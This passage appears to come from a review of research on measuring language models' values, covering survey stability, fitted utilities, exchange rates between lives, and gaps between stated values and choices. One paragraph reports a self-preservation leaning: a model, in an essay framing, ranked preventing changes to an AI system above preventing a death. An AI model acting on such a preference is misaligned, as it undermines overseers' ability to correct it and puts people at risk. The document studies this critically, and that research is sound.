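In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech. The models either gave a score straight away or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The software either always chose the most likely next piece of text or sampled at random.

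These choices could reverse the conclusion. With reasoning and random sampling, the average squared difference between a Mistral model's answers and those of Americans was 0.022, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. This is about the distance between two Western countries. When the most likely text was used instead of random sampling, still with reasoning, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in the comparison. On a ten-point question, these figures correspond to typical gaps of about 1.3 and 3.9 points.

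The close match was also misleading. People's answers to different questions tend to be correlated, and Libovický checked whether each model's answers were correlated in the same way across repeated runs. The Mistral setup closest to Americans on average had a pattern of correlations much further from theirs than that of any country in the comparison. Its answers were also more strongly correlated than people's usually are.

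The design may explain some of this. The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and every run began from the same model and instructions. Any link between two answers must therefore have come from earlier text in the conversation, which makes it a kind of question-order effect. Links between people's answers can also reflect values they held before the interview.

### Answers that persist

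Newer models have given steadier answers in several tests. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models answered each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed, and in 83% of cases a model gave the same answer every time. Order effects were mostly small but reached 23 percentage points in GPT-5-mini. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the values in medical cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fewer than 9% of decisions changed, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only three models the study could have missed a small effect.

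Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their survey ten times to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On about half of the 119 positions, all the models gave the same answer every time. They agreed, for example, that society is unjust and that people should live in harmony with nature. They disagreed on others, such as whether morality has a source beyond the human world. Agreement between models from six companies suggests that the answers come from something their training had in common, though a shared tendency to choose the more moderate-sounding option could also contribute.

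A model's overall score on a questionnaire can change even when most of its individual answers stay the same. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a test that places people on an economic and a social axis. Changing the language moved GPT-3.5, now a very old model, by 2.1 points on the economic axis when the test used its official wording, but the shift disappeared when the questions were paraphrased. Yet across all the models in the study, answers to the official and paraphrased versions agreed more than 90% of the time.

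Comparisons between models may be more reliable than their individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios in which both options were reasonable, and varied the model's role, the topic, the language and the temperature. Some scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking changed little. If one of these changes makes every model look more traditional by the same amount, a researcher can still tell which model is the most traditional, but not how traditional it is.

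The studies by Kang, Libovický, Liu and colleagues, and Andersen and Dichas all used models with no more than 14 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to the strongest systems. But newer models still have some of these problems. GPT-5.6-Luna had the strongest tendency to affirm in Huang's study, and Claude Opus 5 showed several biases when reasoning was off. With maximum reasoning, all of its biases were small, and its ratings of the dilemmas hardly changed.

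A researcher who wanted to know whether a model favours legal rights for rivers could ask in fresh conversations, reverse the statement, swap the options and their labels, and let the model answer in its own words. If the verdict stayed the same, that would be good evidence of a disposition. To find out whether the disposition was more like Ruth's opinion or Daniel's principle, the researcher would need to search the training text for arguments about rivers, or train two copies of a small model, one with those arguments and one without.

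## Comparing the values language models state with the choices they make

A language model may give the same answer to every wording of a question even if the answer reflects no broader disposition. If the answer does reflect one, it should help predict the model's choices elsewhere. For example, a model that ranks honesty above privacy should usually favour honesty when the two conflict in a concrete case. Researchers call the direct answer a stated value and the priority they infer from concrete choices a revealed preference.

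Ruth and Daniel would probably both pass this test, because her opinion and his principle would also apply to a dispute about a particular river. Marta would pass only by luck. But failing the test doesn't prove that a respondent has no values. Someone who generally puts honesty first may reasonably keep a secret when a life depends on it.

### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models have coherent values and that larger models' values are more coherent. They put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the questions, presenting each pair in both orders, to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

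They then gave every outcome a utility, which works like the scores in the kidney studies but can vary from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then:

probability of choosing x = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.5, the kayak has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

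The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

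These results are strong evidence that the choices are not random, but weaker evidence that they reflect values, because a model that always preferred the longer description would also never produce a cycle. Such a crude rule is unlikely here, since the rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages and several sets of option labels. Models might instead rank outcomes by how good most people would think they are, and this is harder to rule out. Nearly everyone would rather see poverty fall than receive a kayak, and a list with many such easy comparisons will produce few cycles. A ranking learned from other people's views would still be a disposition, but it might not settle a close moral question.

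### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve in which the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, then compared the numbers of lives that had equal utility. They reported that for GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan.

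An exchange rate of ten can come from a weak preference if the model's choices depend little on the number of lives saved. In an invented example, saving N lives has a utility of 0.2 × ln(N) in the United States and 0.2 × ln(N) + 0.46 in Japan. Saving ten American lives then has the same utility as saving one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46. But if every utility has a variance of 1, the model chooses to save one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time, and it chooses to save ten American lives over one American life equally often. An exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the choices used to calculate it.

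Forcing a choice also affects the results. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated part of this work in *Randomness, Not Representation* with an option to express indifference, the unequal valuation of lives did not replicate. People's answers about driverless cars changed similarly in Bigman and Gray's survey. A forced choice may show which way a model leans, but not whether nationality should count at all under the model's values.

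### Making an option better

Fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices doesn't show whether they extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making one option gradually better. If a model prefers a protected wetland to a new museum, and a better-protected wetland to the first one, it should also prefer the better-protected wetland to the museum.

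They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They then had the models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A set of seven passed if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. Across 16 model setups, an average of 59.5% of sets passed. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they chose the stronger one 97.3% of the time when comparing two versions directly.

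Model size did not predict the results. From smallest to largest, the three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% without reasoning, and 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated and that reasoning matters more than size.

However, the pass rate is a poor measure of how coherent a model is. A model passes if the differences between versions have no effect on its answers, because its seven results are then equal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its results were notably flat, and only 58.0% of its sets showed a statistically reliable trend. At the other extreme, GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1% even though its results closely fitted a steady trend, because the researchers read its probabilities directly and even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

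Reasoning may have helped the GPT-5.4 models partly by flattening their results, since the share of sets with a reliable trend fell in all three when reasoning was on. The variation in pass rates by subject is better evidence of incoherence. With reasoning off, models averaged 68% on outcomes about life and species but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom.

### Whether models rank moral wrongs

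Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied a similar test to moral judgments alone. They showed five models descriptions of two acts at a time, and the models chose the morally worse one. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 possible pairs of principles. Each model judged all 21 pairs for six groups of acts, ranging from the most to the least severe, with each pair of acts shown in both orders. This produced 60 sets of 21 judgments, which the researchers read from the models' probabilities with reasoning off.

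They compared each set with three descriptions of an orderly judge:

| Description | What it requires | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely applied | The model favours the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly applied | It does so at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | It follows one ranking on some occasions and others on the rest | 13 of 60 |

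GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight firm rankings. The mixture of rankings most resembles a person who holds several views and answers from whichever comes to mind. It allows answers to vary, but within limits. If a model always judges betrayal worse than disrespect and disrespect worse than unfairness, then every ranking in the mixture puts betrayal above unfairness, so the model must always judge betrayal worse than unfairness.

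The 36 sets of judgments that fit a single ranking are evidence of structure, because a model that decided each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin would produce a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

That figure does not mean that most judgments changed, because a single reversed pair is enough to change a ranking. If order reversed each of the 21 pairs with a probability of 10%, at least one would change 89% of the time. Some changes were much larger, though. In one group of acts, reversing the order moved physical harm from first to second-last in Grok's ranking.

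Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. This gave four of the five models a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, but these average rankings matched none of the individual sets. Averaging may have removed noise and uncovered a weak general leaning, as it does for people's answers to many questions on one subject. It can also create a preference from conflicting answers. If a model judges betrayal worse than unfairness with a probability of 90% in one order and 20% in the other, the average is 55%, which counts as a preference. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders, so conflicts of this kind could be hidden in their utilities.

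The common ranking may also reflect the examples more than the principles. People in every group had rated the physical harms as more severe than the acts of disloyalty. A model that judged each act by its severity would therefore put physical harm above disloyalty without ranking the principles.

### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

People ask models to make choices as part of other tasks, such as writing an article. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared plain questions with the same questions placed inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned briefly about the task before choosing between two outcomes. The researchers used 50 outcomes, tested every pair 20 times in each setting, and fitted utilities much as Mazeika and colleagues had.

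The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings. The average move was 2.5 places out of 50. Rankings changed most for animals, human lives and the model's own preservation, and least for world events such as nuclear war. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog, and for none in the other settings.

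Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much exchange rates shifted across the five settings. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the first outcome's utility by the second's in each setting. The largest of the five ratios was a median of 2.47 times the smallest. Two settings typically differed by less, a factor of 1.55. These exchange rates are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives, so they can't be compared directly with the ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives. They can also become very large when the second outcome's utility is close to zero.

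The writing task affected models' choices more than small changes in the prompt did. In a separate experiment, models compared countries on qualities such as how democratic or culturally interesting they are. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. An earlier robustness check could have missed this effect because it had a model read software logs before answering, which gave the model no reason to write for a different audience.

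A model may answer differently in different kinds of text because it is predicting what the user wants in each, not because its values have changed. A columnist might likewise argue differently in a newspaper and on Reddit without changing their mind. Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations. The difference may hardly matter to someone using the model to write articles, because readers will see the choice in the article either way.

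Developers have found similar effects when they ask models about their own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues cite the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In its welfare tests, the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though the tests covered only one family of models.

### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

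*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated values with their choices in dilemmas, while varying the answers that models could give. It tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. It measured stated values by asking models which of two values mattered more, and revealed preferences by using 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions that serve different values.

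In the forced-choice format, models had to pick one side. In the expanded format, they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". GPT-4o mini classified the answers. For each model, the researchers ranked the 16 values by how often they won in the direct comparisons, and ranked them again by how they fared in the dilemmas. They left the neutral answers out of both rankings, then calculated the correlation between the two:

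| Answers for stated values | Answers in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places when the correlation is 0.2, and by between three and four when it is 0.7. The same model could therefore look inconsistent or fairly consistent, depending on whether the direct questions allowed neutral answers.

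When asked to state their values, models gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly continued to take sides, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers almost every time.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that allowing neutral answers for stated values filters out weak preferences and leaves those that also guide choices in dilemmas. This is plausible, but the extra options may also have changed how models answered the pairs where they still chose a value. To check, researchers could take the forced-choice answers and keep only the pairs where each model later chose a value when neutral answers were allowed. If the correlation between stated values and choices in dilemmas rose just as much, filtering alone would explain the increase.

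Leaving out neutral answers also changes what the correlation measures. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. A model with 48.2% neutral answers still chooses between the two values in about 62 pairs, but one with 95% does so in only six. Connecting 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15 comparisons. With fewer, the order of some values depends on how the researchers handle missing comparisons. The researchers excluded models with neutral rates above 99%, but a correlation near zero could still result from having too few choices to rank the values, even if those choices agreed with the model's stated values.

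They exclude neutral answers because these do not put one value above another and counting them would create many ties. Both reasons are good if the goal is to rank values. But a model that answers "depends" to a direct question and then weighs each dilemma on its facts may be consistent, and this method discards the evidence of that. Reporting the share of neutral answers with each correlation would at least show how much of the model's behaviour the correlation covers.

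The researchers also put each model's own ranking of values in its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. A general ranking of 16 values may be a poor guide to a particular case for both models and people.

### What "depends" may mean

When asked whether truthfulness or privacy should come first, a model may answer "depends" because training gave it no leaning either way. It may also give that answer because it has a considered view that neither value should always come first. Or its developer may have trained it to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, in which case it could have a strong leaning that appears only when it has to choose.

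The rise in correlation for LLaMA-3.1-405B is consistent with many neutral answers having replaced weak leanings. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a model whose neutrality is a considered position would also give unstable answers when forced to choose a side. Trained caution would be more likely if a model stayed neutral even when one option was clearly worse, as in a choice between a trivial breach of privacy and a lie that would lead to someone's death.

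Researchers could ask a model what its answer depends on, then supply those facts. A model with a considered view should choose a side once it knows, for instance, whose secret it is and whom the lie would hurt. If it chose the same side under different wordings, that would be good evidence of a disposition that depends on those facts. A model with no leaning might keep giving neutral answers or start choosing by the order of the options. The model's explanation alone would not be enough evidence, since a model can list sensible conditions without following them.

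"It depends" is also a more reasonable answer to a question about abstract values than to most survey questions. Daniel might decline to say whether farmers' livelihoods or healthy rivers matter more in general, but he could still decide a case about one dam.

### Questionnaires compared with advice

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with people. Both completed a standard questionnaire about ten values, including security, tradition, achievement and concern for others. They also chose between possible actions in situations taken from 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice. The researchers used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 to write the actions, each expressing one of the ten values.

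The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers analysed. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the difference between them means little. Rewording the prompts changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9.3% on average and their choices by 2.5%, so the scores were less stable than the choices.

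The weak correlation may not show that models fail to act on their values, because an action can be popular for being sensible advice, whatever value it expresses. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still tell a stranger to see a doctor. In the Reddit situations, all ten models made almost identical choices, with every pair correlating at 0.99 or higher, and the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's. A better comparison would use actions that independent judges had rated as equally good advice.

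### Ratings, choices and written answers

Using different situations for each method makes it hard to tell why results differ. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models the same 5,144 situations in several formats. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. The study covered 35 model setups, but 15 were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and many setups gave too few usable answers.

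Ratings predicted choices reasonably well. In all 17 setups with enough data, the model chose the response it had rated higher more often than chance, and ten setups also met the researchers' stricter checks. The median rate was about 73%, counting tied ratings as half, compared with 50% for chance. Because the ratings and choices concerned the same responses, the result shows that two ways of judging a response agree, but it is less direct evidence that a general value guides both.

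The researchers also used other AI systems to identify which of ten values each response or written answer expressed. The median correlation between a model's value profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and written answers, and 0.43 for ratings and written answers. The median was only 0.037 between a separate 40-item questionnaire and the written answers.

The correlations for written answers are low partly because text is hard to score. The main scoring method found no value in almost half of the written answers, while another found several in nearly every one. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore do not claim that the formats share one value profile. They also do not conclude that the profiles differ, because they treat the gap in scoring as missing evidence.

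The clearest result was that models preferred their own earlier answers to the prepared responses in all 17 setups that met the study's standards. The median score was 0.79. This score is the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus the share in which it chose the prepared response in both.

If a model chooses the answer it wrote over prepared ones, the same disposition might shape both its writing and its choice. But the model may also favour its own style, or its answer may be more detailed than the others. Researchers could have another system rewrite all the answers in the same style and at the same length. If the model still chose its own position, style would no longer explain the preference.

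### Choices that the model has to carry out

A language model that chooses an action in a dilemma is still only answering a question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which the choice has a consequence. The model picks one of two tasks or questions and then has to complete or answer it. The options include tedious tasks, tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and questions from Quora. The study's statistical analysis also accounts for any tendency of the language model to choose the first or second option because of its position.

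This comes closer to what economists mean by a revealed preference, although nobody knows whether doing a tedious task makes a model any worse off. Researchers could also use the design for moral questions. A model that had endorsed legal rights for rivers could choose between writing a court brief for the river's guardian and one for the farmers, and then have to write the brief it chose. If it usually chose the guardian's brief across different rivers and writing tasks, its stated value would have predicted what it did. Researchers would also need to offer it pairs of briefs on unrelated subjects, to check whether it just preferred to write for whoever brings the case.
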